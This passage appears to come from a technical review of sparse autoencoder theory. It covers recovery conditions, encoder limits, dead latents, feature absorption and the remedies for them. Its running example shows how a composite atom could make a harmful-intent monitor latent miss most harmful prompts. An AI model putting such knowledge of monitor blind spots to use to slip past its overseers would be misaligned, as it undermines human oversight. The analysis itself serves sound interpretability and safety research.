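An autoencoder may not find the sparse solution even when it is unique. Wang and colleagues generated data from 100 random atoms in 80 dimensions, with 5 active at a time. The spark of such a dictionary is almost certainly 81, and uniqueness only requires it to exceed 10. An ordinary TopK autoencoder still learned atoms whose average cosine similarity with the true ones was only 0.48.

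### When the penalty selects the right atoms

*Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004) gives an exact recovery condition under which two standard methods find the sparse code. One chooses the code with the smallest sum of absolute values among all codes that reproduce x. The other, orthogonal matching pursuit, picks one atom at a time. The condition holds if regressing each inactive atom on the active ones gives coefficients whose absolute values sum to less than 1.

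Tropp's sum adds the absolute values of the coefficients in the irrepresentable condition, so they can't cancel and the sum covers every code on the same active atoms, whatever its signs. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) applies a simpler version, μ < 1/(2k − 1), to autoencoders. This is the coherence bound above, rearranged, and Zhao and Yu found the same limit for correlations in the lasso.

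Non-negative codes need less. Let the columns of D_S be the active atoms, and minimise

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σzᵢ, with every zᵢ ≥ 0

As in the ordinary lasso, shrinkage leaves a residual r that has an inner product of λ with each active atom. Raising an inactive latent from zero pays only if its atom's inner product with r exceeds λ. A large negative inner product does no harm, because the latent can't go below zero. If the right latents are active, the residual is

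r = λ D_S (D_Sᵀ D_S)⁻¹ 1

where 1 is a vector of ones. So the other latents stay silent if

d_jᵀ D_S (D_Sᵀ D_S)⁻¹ 1 < 1

for every inactive atom d_j. In addition, λ must be small enough that no true latent shrinks to zero.

The difference between the one-sided and two-sided conditions matters in practice. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) note in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that dictionaries often contain an atom and its near-opposite, because a latent with only positive values can't represent both directions. Such a pair has a coherence close to 1, so it violates Tropp's condition. But when only one of the two is active, the one-sided total for the other is close to −1, which is harmless.

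If we draw each atom as an arrow of length 1 from the origin and lay a flat surface through the tips of the active ones, the condition requires all other tips to lie on the same side of the surface as the origin. When there are more dimensions than active atoms, many surfaces pass through the active tips, and the formula gives one of them. If x contains no noise and the code must reproduce it exactly, the condition only has to hold for at least one of these surfaces, not necessarily the one the formula gives, according to *Equivalence and Strong Equivalence between Sparsest and Least ℓ1-Norm Nonnegative Solutions* (2013), provided that the active atoms are independent.

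The formula depends only on the angles between atoms, so co-occurrence doesn't affect whether the code for one prompt is right. If harmful intent, m, and violent vocabulary, s, are orthogonal and no other atom resembles them, the L1 code separates them perfectly, however often they occur together.

### How many latents may be active

The coherence bound is too strict to be very informative about real autoencoders. With 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the coherence is at least about 0.033, so the bound cannot guarantee recovery of more than 15 active latents. If the atoms point in random directions, the coherence is about 0.19, and the bound guarantees recovery of only three. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this by constraining the decoder so that the spark and a refined coherence condition are good enough. That makes the dictionary's codes easier to recover, but it doesn't make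 the atoms match the directions the language model uses.

Coherence depends only on the worst pair of atoms, which most inputs don't involve. Wainwright's formula for independent, normally distributed predictors gives a more typical limit. With 768 coordinates as the observations and 4,096 random atoms as the variables, the L1 code should usually identify the correct latents when no more than about 43 are active. Autoencoders of this size often have about 40 active latents, which would be just within the limit if their atoms were random. Learned atoms have more structure, so the actual limit could be much lower.

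### A composite atom

Training can add a third atom, c = (m + s)/√2, to the dictionary if the two features often occur together. For a prompt that contains both features, the correct code activates m and s and leaves c at zero. Since m and s are orthogonal, the total for c is the sum of its cosines with them, 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41, so the condition fails.

If both features have strength 1, x = m + s. The separate atoms reconstruct x with activations that sum to 2, while the composite atom c reconstructs it by itself with an activation of 1.41. The L1 code therefore activates only c, and the latents for m and s are zero even though their atoms match the features exactly.

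In the example with 1,000 prompts, 90 of the 100 harmful prompts also contain violent words. If the features always have strength 1 when present, the composite fires on those 90 and the latent for m fires on only the other 10. A monitor that used only the latent for m would miss 90 per cent of the harmful prompts.

The strengths will usually differ. If m has strength a and s has a smaller strength b, there are two exact codes with two active latents:

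x = am + bs

x = (a − b)m + 1.41bc

The L1 penalty is a + b for the first and a + 0.41b for the second, so it is again lower for the composite. The latent for m then has an activation of a − b, the amount by which intent exceeds violence. If intent has strength 1 and violence 0.8, that activation is 0.2.

A penalty on the number of active latents, as in JumpReLU, is the same for these two codes. But when the strengths a and b are close, the penalty still makes it better to use the composite c alone. Dropping the second latent leaves a squared error of (a − b)²/2, which lowers the total loss if the error is less than the penalty for one latent. With strengths of 1 and 0.8, the error is 0.02.

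Unequal blends have the same problem. Any atom that is a positive combination of several active atoms has a total above 1, because the active atoms point in different directions and their coefficients must add up to more than 1 for the result to have length 1. An atom that only partly resembles the active ones can also fail. If 40 orthogonal atoms are active, a cosine of 0.025 with each of them is enough to reach the limit.

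### What a one-layer encoder misses

The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's code and the best one. The name refers to training one encoder for all inputs instead of running a separate calculation for each. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that the gap disappears only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every input.

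O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a one-layer encoder can't recover every code with two active latents if there are more latents than dimensions. Suppose it could. When only latent j is active, the encoder must compute a value of zero or less for latent i. When both are active, the value for i is the strength of i plus the value that j alone produced, because the calculation is linear up to that point. This sum must equal the strength of i, so j's contribution must be exactly zero. Since this holds for every pair, the encoder matrix times the dictionary would be a diagonal matrix whose rank equals the number of latents. That is impossible because the rank of this product can't exceed the number of dimensions.

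The theorem concerns perfect recovery of every possible code. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that an encoder may do well on most of the codes that occur. *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery* (Arpit, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) had shown that one layer recovers codes approximately if its weights are highly incoherent and its offsets are suitable, and that the approximation improves as the codes become sparser.

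The size of the gap therefore has to be measured. O'Neill and colleagues did this on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 features active at a time. They gave each method the true dictionary and measured how well its codes correlated with the true ones. An encoder with an extra layer achieved a correlation nearly 10 per cent higher than a standard encoder's, and optimising the code separately for each input did best.

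In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) separated errors in the code from errors in the dictionary at a more realistic scale. They generated 768-dimensional vectors from random atoms, with about 60 active in each vector, and trained autoencoders on these vectors. Then they kept the learned dictionary and calculated new codes by minimising the L1 loss for each input. The table gives the average cosine between learned and true atoms, and the correlation of the codes with the true ones.

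| Autoencoder | True atoms | Cosine of atoms | Encoder's codes | Recalculated codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (ReLU) | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| L1 (ReLU) | 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| L1 (ReLU) | 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Recalculating the codes removed most of the error when the dictionary was good, because that error came from the encoder, but it hardly helped when the dictionary was bad. Even when the correlation is high, a few latents can still be wrong on each input. By Wainwright's formula, selecting exactly the right 60 active atoms out of 3,072 would require about 1,020 dimensions.

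Some errors come from how features are stored rather than from a poor encoder. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives an optimal autoencoder for features stored in opposite pairs or regular polygons, and finds that it underestimates some features and misses others entirely. For example, if two features point in opposite directions and have strengths of 1 and 0.6, their sum is 0.4 in the first direction. The encoder returns 0.4 for the first feature and 0 for the second. No other encoder can reliably do better, because the activation would be the same if the first feature had a strength of 0.4 and the second were absent.

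O'Neill and colleagues argue that Bricken and colleagues' weak encoder is too restrictive, because many layers of computation produce each activation. They trained several kinds of autoencoder on GPT-2 small, then asked a language model to explain latents and predict where they fire. The median score was 0.83 with an extra encoder layer and about 0.6 with the standard encoder. This suggests that stronger encoders needn't produce obscure latents. It doesn't resolve Bricken and colleagues' concern about features that the model being studied can't access, since a latent can be easy to explain even if that model never uses it.

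### The adaptive elastic net autoencoder

In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) apply lasso theory to dead latents, which no longer fire on any input. They state that dictionaries for large language models necessarily violate the irrepresentable condition, because these dictionaries have many more atoms than dimensions and their atoms are highly collinear.

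They don't prove that the same condition decides which latents fire, and it is true only in a limited sense. In any dictionary with more atoms than dimensions, some atoms are linearly dependent, so some vector has two codes that use different sets of atoms. At most one of these codes can be the unique L1 solution, so the condition fails for at least one of the sets. But the condition only needs to hold for sets that are active together on real inputs. It always holds when a single latent is active, unless two atoms are identical. One would have to measure whether a trained dictionary violates it on typical inputs.

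Chaudhry and colleagues attribute dead latents to unstable codes. If two active atoms have a cosine of 0.99, a small change in x can cause a change ten times as large in the best code. A one-layer encoder would need very large weights to follow such changes. They argue that training instead pushes the latents for these atoms below zero, where they receive no gradient and never recover.

Their autoencoder changes the L1 loss by adding a penalty of λ₂ times the sum of squared activations, as in the elastic net, and by giving each latent its own L1 penalty, as in the adaptive lasso. A running average of each latent's activity replaces the adaptive lasso's initial estimate, so rarely active latents receive a larger penalty. They proved that, with the squared penalty, the best code changes by at most 1/(2√(2λ₂)) times the change in x. With the λ₂ of 0.0001 that they used on Meta's language model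 Llama 3.1 8B, this limit is 35 times the change in x. For the pair of atoms with a cosine of 0.99, the squared penalty lowers the sensitivity only from 10 to 9.8, so it matters only where the active atoms are almost exactly linearly dependent.

To test the method at high coherence, they generated data from 1,024 atoms in 256 dimensions, with 16 active at a time. The atoms shared a common component that gave them cosines of about 0.9. All the methods worked reasonably well without the shared component. When it was present and about 16 latents were active, 97.7 per cent of the TopK autoencoder's latents died, compared with 40.9 per cent of their method's. With about 32 active latents, the figures were 96.5 and 41.0 per cent.

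This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons. First, none of the autoencoders had the auxiliary loss that normally revives dead latents in TopK training. Gao and colleagues found up to 90 per cent dead latents without such measures, but only 7 per cent in their largest autoencoder, which had an auxiliary loss and a better starting point for the encoder. Second, the irrepresentable condition tolerates equal positive cosines. If all the cosines were 0.9, the total with 16 active atoms would be 0.993, just below the limit. The test is therefore more informative about nearly redundant atoms than about clear violations of the condition.

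On real activations the results were mixed. In Pythia-70M, a small research model, their method had more dead latents than TopK with about 16 active latents (6.6 against 2.3 per cent) and fewer with about 32 (1.3 against 13.9 per cent). In Llama 3.1 8B, with about 128 active latents, it had fewer dead latents than TopK (39 against 80 per cent) but explained less of the variance (47 against 66 per cent).

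A dead latent wastes capacity, but it never fires, so nobody can mistake it for a mechanism as they might a proxy. An autoencoder without dead latents may still be full of composites, and these measures would not reveal it. Chaudhry and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of their method identifies the right latents. However, the theorem concerns which latents are used anywhere in the data set, so it doesn't guarantee that the right ones fire on a particular prompt.

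The adaptive penalties could even entrench a composite. In the example with m, s and c, the L1 code activates c on 90 prompts and m on only 10. With the exponent Chaudhry and colleagues chose for Llama, the L1 penalty on m would then be about 3.6 times the penalty on c.

### Encoders that work in steps

An encoder can also build its code in several steps. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduces an autoencoder based on matching pursuit. The encoder starts with x as the residual, picks the atom with the largest inner product with the residual, subtracts that atom's contribution and repeats. Each choice depends on the earlier ones, so the encoder can respond to features that a single projection would miss. After each step the residual is orthogonal to the atom just chosen, but not necessarily to earlier ones. Orthogonal matching pursuit makes it orthogonal to all the chosen atoms by recalculating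 their strengths after each choice.

In the composite example, matching pursuit sometimes does better than the L1 penalty. The inner products of x with m, s and c are a, b and 0.71(a + b). If b is less than 0.41a, m has the largest inner product, so the encoder correctly picks m first and then s. If b is larger, it picks c first. For example, with strengths of 1 and 0.5, it gives c an activation of 1.06 and then m only 0.25. The L1 code with a small λ picks the composite in both cases. This agrees with *Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS* (2014), which proves that orthogonal matching pursuit tolerates more coherence when the true strengths fall off steeply, with the limit on μ rising from 1/(2k − 1) towards 1/k.

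*From Flat to Hierarchical* tests the matching pursuit autoencoder on an artificial tree of concepts, in which atoms at different levels are orthogonal and atoms at the same level may resemble one another. Matching pursuit reproduced both patterns, and the other autoencoders did not. The test suits the method, because subtracting a general concept before looking for a specific one works best when the two are orthogonal. On images of handwritten digits, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) found that matching pursuit learned a more coherent dictionary than one-layer encoders did, but that the atoms it selected for any one image were quite distinct. So the coherence of a whole dictionary can be a poor guide to how similar the atoms that fire together are.

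Choi and colleagues compared matching pursuit with other methods on two vision models and two language models. Across training runs with different random starting points, it learned similar atoms but assigned them much less consistent codes. Its best single latent for recognising a text category also performed worse than those from the other methods. On GPT-2 small, that latent scored an average of 0.67 over 113 tasks, compared with 0.74 or 0.75 for the others, where 0.5 is chance.

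### Codes that come out the same twice

Nobody knows the true code for a real activation, so several recent proposals require only that two training runs on the same data give the same result. Nelson and colleagues call an autoencoder identifiable if independent runs yield nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign. They proved that agreement on the atoms isn't enough, because for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well with different active latents. This can happen with the dictionary of m, s and c, for example, since m + s has two exact codes.

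Nelson and colleagues' remedy is a condition on the atoms that fire on either of two inputs. The squared length of any combination of these atoms must be between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times the sum of its squared coefficients. If m, s and c are all among them, the condition fails, because m + s − 1.41c has length zero. The condition applies only to sets of atoms that occur in the data, whereas classical theory requires it of every small set, which is infeasible to check. Nelson and colleagues proved that if the latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations, two autoencoders that meet the condition agree more and more closely as their reconstruction error goes to zero.

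To apply this, they started from TopK, allowed latents to be negative, penalized violations of the condition during training, and finally replaced the encoder with one that works in five steps. The table shows reconstruction error and the overlap between two runs, which is the number of latents active in both divided by the number active in either.

| Autoencoder | Artificial data: error | Artificial data: overlap | Pythia-160M: error | Pythia-160M: overlap |
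|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.11 | 0.166 | 0.40 |
| With negative values | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.177 | 0.63 |
| With penalty as well | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.179 | 0.53 |
| With five-step encoder as well | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.148 | 0.38 |

On artificial data, the encoder clearly limited the overlap. When Nelson and colleagues applied orthogonal matching pursuit to the dictionaries in the second row, the overlap rose from 0.49 to 0.91. TopK was at a disadvantage here because the true codes had negative values, which it couldn't represent. On Pythia-160M, the five-step encoder had the lowest error but also the lowest overlap. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to difficulty training it. An error of about 0.15 is also far from the limit in which their theorem guarantees agreement.

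Choi and colleagues do not use an encoder. For each input, they minimise the L1 loss, then undo the shrinkage by re-estimating the strengths of the selected latents without the L1 penalty. They then update the dictionary. They also penalise atoms that fire together and are too similar. This recovered the atoms and codes almost perfectly in all 16 of their artificial settings, which had up to 12,288 atoms. However, the atoms pointed in random directions and occurred independently, so the method was not tested on awkward angles or on features that tend to occur together.

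On the four real models, matched atoms from different runs had an average cosine of 0.84, and their codes had a correlation of 0.78. These figures were 18 and 36 per cent higher, respectively, than the average of six other autoencoders. In the artificial data, methods with more consistent codes also had more accurate ones, and the correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.99. But consistency can't rule out a composite, because two runs that both learn c agree perfectly. If c fires without m and s, the penalty on similar atoms wouldn't remove it either.

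*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) derives bounds on how far a code can be from the true code even when the dictionary is correct and the reconstruction is exact. The upper bound depends on the coherence of the dictionary and the sparsity of the codes, while the lower bound comes from instability between encoder and decoder. A training penalty that makes codes more self-consistent improved recovery on artificial and real data. If self-consistency means that decoding a code and encoding the result returns the same code, a composite also passes this test. An activation of 1.41 on c decodes to m + s, and an exact L1 encoder maps m + s back to 1.41 on c.

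## What happens to features that occur together when the dictionary itself is learned?

In the running example, 130 of the 1,000 prompts have harmful intent (m), violent vocabulary (s) or both. Of these, 90 have both, 10 have only the intent and 30 have only the vocabulary. Whether training can separate m from s depends on the 40 prompts that have only one. We assume that the autoencoder has at least as many latents as there are features and that its codes minimise the loss exactly, so neither a shortage of latents nor a weak encoder causes the errors.

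### Features that never come apart

Suppose first that m and s always occur together and always with equal strengths. Every activation vector that contains them then contains some multiple of m + s, and this sum has endless other decompositions. For any vector d,

m + s = (m + d) + (s − d)

A dictionary with atoms along m + d and s − d reproduces the data as well as the true one does, and so does a dictionary with the single atom c = (m + s)/√2, no matter how much data there is. A sparsity penalty favours the dictionary with c, because it needs one active latent instead of two. If the language model's later layers use only m, revealing this would require an experiment that changes m without changing s.

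Variation in the strengths helps only partly. Suppose both features are still always active, but the ratio of their strengths ranges from ½ to 2. In the plane of m and s, the activation vectors now fill a wedge whose edges are the directions 2m + s and m + 2s. Two atoms along these edges can reproduce every vector in the wedge with a lower L1 penalty than m and s. For the vector m + s, the penalty is 1.49 instead of 2. Narrowing the wedge between two atoms lowers the penalty for the vectors inside it, so with two latents the L1 penalty pushes the atoms inwards until they reach the edges of the data. Those edges are m and s only if each feature sometimes occurs with little or none of the other.

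Hillar and Sommer proved in 2015 that, under two conditions, any dictionary of the same size as the true one that reproduces the inputs with k active latents must match it up to order and scale, whatever method found it. The first condition is that no vector can have two different codes with k or fewer active latents, which holds if the true dictionary's spark exceeds 2k. The second is that the data vary enough, with sufficiently many inputs for every possible set of k features and no accidental linear dependencies among the feature strengths.

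The condition on the data is very hard to meet. With 4,096 features and 5 active at a time, there are about 10¹⁶ possible sets of active features, over a million times the 8 billion activation vectors that Bricken and colleagues used. The theorem also takes the number of atoms as given, and nobody knows that number for a language model. But the condition is only sufficient, so a dictionary may be unique with much less data.

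Gribonval and Schnass showed in 2010 that far fewer inputs are enough for the weaker guarantee that the true dictionary is a local minimum of the L1 objective, meaning that no small change to the atoms lowers the objective. Their result covers dictionaries with as many atoms as dimensions. If the features switch on and off independently, with normally distributed strengths, and the atoms are incoherent enough, the required number of inputs grows only slightly faster than the number of atoms. Independence matters because it makes each feature occur both with and without every other.

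### What an optimal dictionary rules out

Features in a language model are rarely independent. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, extended this local analysis to non-negative codes and dictionaries of any size, without assumptions about how the data arose. Take two latents i and j that are each sometimes off, and look only at the inputs where i is off. Let low and high be the smallest and largest activations of j on those inputs, and let mean be the average activation of j over all inputs. In an optimal dictionary,

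low/mean − 1 ≤ −cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) ≤ high/mean − 1

where dᵢ and dⱼ are the two atoms. The full condition makes a similar demand on all the latents jointly. It is necessary for a dictionary to be optimal, but not sufficient.

A strong correlation doesn't violate this condition by itself. In the running example, m and s have a correlation of 0.80 and a cosine of 0. When s is off, m still ranges from 0 to 1 because of the 10 prompts that express only intent. Its mean is 0.10, so the bounds are −1 and 9. With m and s swapped, the bounds are −1 and 7.3. Zero lies between the bounds in both cases. Dorrell concludes that dictionary learning can recover dependent features as long as each still covers its full range when the others are off.

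Suppose that harmful intent always comes with violent vocabulary, but the vocabulary can occur without the intent. When s is off, m is off too, so low and high are both zero. The condition then requires a cosine of exactly 1, which means the two atoms would have to be identical. Therefore, no latent in an optimal solution is active only when another is active, whatever the angle between their atoms.

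A short calculation explains why. Let p be the atom of the general latent and q the atom of the specific latent, which fires only when the general one does. Their activations are z_p and z_q. For any small number ε,

z_p p + z_q q = (z_p − ε z_q) p + z_q (q + ε p)

The two sides are the same vector, so the reconstruction doesn't change. The right-hand side adds a little of p to the specific atom, which lowers the general latent's activation by ε z_q. Rescaling the new atom to length 1 raises the specific latent's activation by only about ε cos(p, q) z_q, so the penalty falls unless the atoms are identical. This works because the general latent is always active when the specific one is, so its activation can be reduced. If the specific latent sometimes fired alone, the general one would need a negative activation on those inputs.

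Dorrell tested the condition on an autoencoder trained on web text for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, which form about 14 million ordered pairs, no pair violated it. Some pairs did violate it when Dorrell ran the same autoencoder on French or German Wikipedia or on computer code. For example, a latent for French loan words fires widely on French text, including whenever a grammatical latent for words like "as" fires. So a dictionary without nested latents is no evidence that the language model lacks nested features, because optimal training would remove such pairs anyway.

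Passing the test is weak evidence that the atoms are right, because a single exceptional input can be enough to satisfy the bounds, whereas the loss depends on how common the exceptions are. In the running example with two latents and the loss ½‖x − Dz‖² + λΣzᵢ, tilting the atom for m by a small angle t towards s lowers the loss by about λt on each of the 90 prompts with both features and adds an error of t²/2 on each of the 10 prompts with only intent. The best tilt is therefore about 9λ radians, or 5 degrees if λ is 0.01. If only 1 of the 100 harmful prompts lacked violent words, the atom would tilt all the way to the composite c at the same λ, even though m and s would still satisfy the condition.

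### When intent always brings vocabulary

The nested case shows what training does instead of learning m and s. Let vocabulary occur alone with probability p₁ and together with intent with probability p₂. Both features have strength 1 when present, and their directions are orthogonal. Two dictionaries of the same size then reproduce the data perfectly:

| Atoms | L1 cost, vocabulary alone | L1 cost, both features | Average L1 cost |
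|---|---|---|---|
| s and m | 1 | 2 | p₁ + 2p₂ |
| s and (m + s)/√2 | 1 | 1.41 | p₁ + 1.41p₂ |

The second has a lower penalty if the features ever occur together. Penalizing the number of active latents gives the same ranking, since the average number is p₁ + 2p₂ for the true atoms and p₁ + p₂ for the others.

Suppose that all 100 harmful prompts contain violent words, and so do 30 harmless ones. The average loss is 0.23 for the true atoms and 0.17 for the lower-loss dictionary. In the lower-loss dictionary, the vocabulary latent has exactly the right direction but fires only on the 30 harmless prompts, so it misses 77 per cent of the prompts with violent vocabulary. The other latent detects intent perfectly, firing on exactly the 100 harmful prompts, but its atom is the composite c, which contains as much of s as of m. Steering with it would also change whatever the model does with violent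 vocabulary.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this failure in *A is for Absorption*. They considered a series of solutions running from no absorption to full absorption, and proved that reconstruction stays perfect throughout while the L1 penalty steadily falls. A one-layer encoder can implement all these solutions. For full absorption, the general latent takes the dot product of the activation with s − m, which gives 1 for vocabulary alone and 0 when intent is present. The same encoder could equally well detect s and m separately, so its limitations don't explain the absorption.

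They confirmed this by training an autoencoder with four latents on artificial data with four orthogonal features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder learned all four. When one feature could occur only together with another, the autoencoder learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still learned the other two correctly. A variant of TopK, trained without any L1 penalty, also learned an absorbed solution in a similar test with 12 features.

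Chanin and colleagues found that absorption was only partial when the general feature varied in strength or the specific feature sometimes occurred without it. In the first case, a fixed composite could no longer reproduce every input, so the general latent fired weakly to make up the difference. Its activation was 0.22 instead of 1 when both features had strength 1, and it did not fire when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75. In the second case, where the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 per cent of the time, the general latent's activation was 0.67 when both were present. Intent and vocabulary in real text are probably closer to these intermediate cases, since there are exceptions like the polite request for help getting into a neighbour's email.

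### Extra latents go to common combinations

If there are more latents than features, training can move away from the true dictionary even when no feature is nested in another. Dorrell proved that adding a latent can lower the loss whenever some input has a residual longer than λ. With orthogonal true atoms and k active features, the L1 penalty leaves λ of each active feature unexplained, so the residual has length λ√k, which exceeds λ when two or more features are active. So if any of these features occur together, the true dictionary is not optimal for an autoencoder with spare latents.

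With unlimited latents, the optimal dictionary has one atom for every direction that an activation vector lies in, and only one latent fires on each input. A real autoencoder has far too few latents for that, so training assigns them to the directions that reduce the total sparsity penalty most. A latent for c reduces the penalty by 0.59 on each of the 90 prompts with both intent and vocabulary, or by 53 in total. If the two features had the same frequencies but were independent, they would occur together on about 12 prompts, and the total reduction would be only 7. Features that often occur together are therefore among the first to get a composite latent.

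The same reasoning explains feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found that a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, was replaced in a larger autoencoder by separate latents for digits, letters and encoded plain text. Dorrell points out that these latents satisfy the optimality condition because they are mutually exclusive, whereas a general latent that fired alongside them would violate it. Absorption is a variant of splitting in which the general latent remains but covers only the cases that no specific latent covers.

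### Absorption in language models

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues used the first letters of words as features, because their true values are known. They gave the small model Gemma-2-2B prompts that list words with their first letters and end with a word whose letter the model has to supply. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, for each letter on the activations at that last word. Google DeepMind had released autoencoders for this model with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and Chanin and colleagues searched these for the latent most similar to each probe.

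These letter latents never classified words as well as the probes did. In autoencoders with few active latents, they rarely fired on a wrong word but missed many right ones. With many active latents, they missed fewer but fired on more wrong words.

One latent in layer 3 looked like a good detector of words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. This score combines the share of the latent's firings that are correct with the share of S words it detects. Yet the latent did not fire on "short", even though the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. A different latent, which fires on variants of "short", fired instead. Its cosine with the S probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But its activation on "short" was about five times the main latent's typical activation on other S words, so it contributed about as much of the S direction as the main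 latent normally does.

Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model used this contribution. They set each latent to zero and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to the average score for the other letters. Removing the "short" latent lowered this relative score by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. They repeated the test after subtracting the S direction from the latent's atom, and the effect disappeared. Without this second step, one could easily have concluded that the model relies on the meaning of "short" to spell it. One might just as easily conclude that the model doesn't use the S direction for this word, because the main S latent doesn't activate on "short" and removing it there has no effect.

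To count such cases, they collected the words that a letter's probe classified correctly but the letter's latents missed. A word counted as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect on its spelling had a cosine of at least 0.025 with the probe and that latent's effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones and a few they trained on two other small models. The rate was higher in wider and sparser autoencoders.

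Absorption is probably more common than this count suggests, because the count leaves out words on which the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorption. It also can't cover the layers after 17, where the model has already moved the spelling information to a later token. But spelling is unusually prone to absorption, because every occurrence of "short" starts with S, and few pairs of concepts in ordinary text are so strictly nested. The experiment shows that training absorbs nested features in language models, but it gives little idea of how often this happens to a feature like harmful intent.

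Absorption may also make interventions unreliable. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter that the model named by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. This often worked in the best autoencoders, but the averages combined words for which the edit worked completely with words for which it had no effect. Absorption is one possible explanation, since switching off a latent that is already inactive changes nothing.

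### Matryoshka autoencoders

One remedy is to train the dictionary so that the loss rises when a general latent fails to fire. A Matryoshka autoencoder does this by ordering its latents and training several nested dictionaries at once. The first few latents must reconstruct the activations on their own, as must a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss sums the errors of all these reconstructions.

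In the nested example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the vocabulary latent, with atom s. If this latent is inactive on a harmful prompt, the reconstruction misses the whole vector m + s and the squared error is 2. If it fires with strength 1, only m is missing and the error is 1. The composite latent isn't in the smallest dictionary, so it can't make up for an inactive vocabulary latent there. *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports that this design completely avoided absorption in artificial data made to provoke it, and reduced absorption in a four-layer model trained on simple stories while keeping the abstract latents.

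The drawback of this remedy is that the inner dictionaries have too few latents, which makes an autoencoder mix correlated features. For the smallest dictionary on its own, with 30 prompts that contain only vocabulary and 100 that contain both features, the single atom that minimises squared error is 0.65m + 0.76s rather than s. The latent would fire on all 130 prompts, as it should, but its direction would be almost as wrong as the composite's. If 100 prompts contained only vocabulary and 10 contained both, the best atom would contain only 0.10 of m. The method is therefore likely to work best when the general feature is much more common than any specific feature nested in it, as "starts with S" is compared with "short".

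It also removes absorption's sparsity advantage, because a prompt with both features again needs two active latents. If the total number of active latents is fixed, this leaves fewer for everything else. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that even autoencoders trained with hierarchical objectives did not faithfully capture its artificial trees of concepts.

Another idea is to tie the encoder to the decoder, so that each latent reads the same direction it writes. This excludes the absorbed solution above, in which the general latent reads s − m but writes s. Tying seemed to solve absorption in artificial data, but *Broken Latents* reports that tied autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B still appeared to have absorption or a similar problem.

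### What the positive theorems assume

Several recent proofs show that sparse autoencoders can recover the true features. They don't contradict absorption, because they exclude or neglect features that often occur together. The main proofs are in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2026), *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) and *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. In the table, n is the number of features.

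| Source | Active features per input | Co-occurrence | Angles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | At most a small fixed number | Far below 1/√n for every pair | Cosines near zero | The directions are identifiable, and a simplified training method finds them |
| *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* | Almost never more than one | Features are independent | No positive cosines | The true dictionary is optimal, and is the only optimum if there are exactly n latents |
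| Tang and colleagues | Rarely more than one | Too rare to matter | Cosines near zero | The true dictionary has almost no error, but others can match it |

Chen and colleagues make the most realistic assumptions, since they allow several features to be active at once and don't need to know how many features exist. They measure co-occurrence by the share of inputs with one feature that also contain another. In an experiment with 256 features in 48 dimensions, with 3 active at a time, the share of features recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√n, where n is the number of features. That limit is about 0.06 here and would be 0.01 with 10,000 features. In the running example, 90 per cent of the prompts with intent also contain violent vocabulary, and for nested features the figure is 100 per cent. Both are far above the limit, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

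Their training method is based on another finding, that a latent learns a feature reliably when its activation frequency matches the feature's frequency, f. In theory, the target frequency should be above f but below roughly √f. The method adjusts each latent's offset to reach its target, and an improved version gives different groups of latents different targets. This helps with features that differ in frequency, but not with features that occur together.

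*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* avoids the problem by taking a limit in which each feature is almost always absent. Two features are then almost never active at once, so composites offer no sparsity advantage. An autoencoder with 40 active latents per token is very far from this limit. The proof also applies to an autoencoder that has no L1 penalty and uses the same weights in its encoder and decoder.

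Tang and colleagues also assume extreme sparsity, meaning each feature is active with probability p of at most 1/n. They replace the loss with a sum of the errors for each feature on its own, and bound the difference by n²p²C, where C is the largest squared error on any input. If p is 1/n, the bound is C, which is uninformative. If p is 1/(10n), the bound is C/100.

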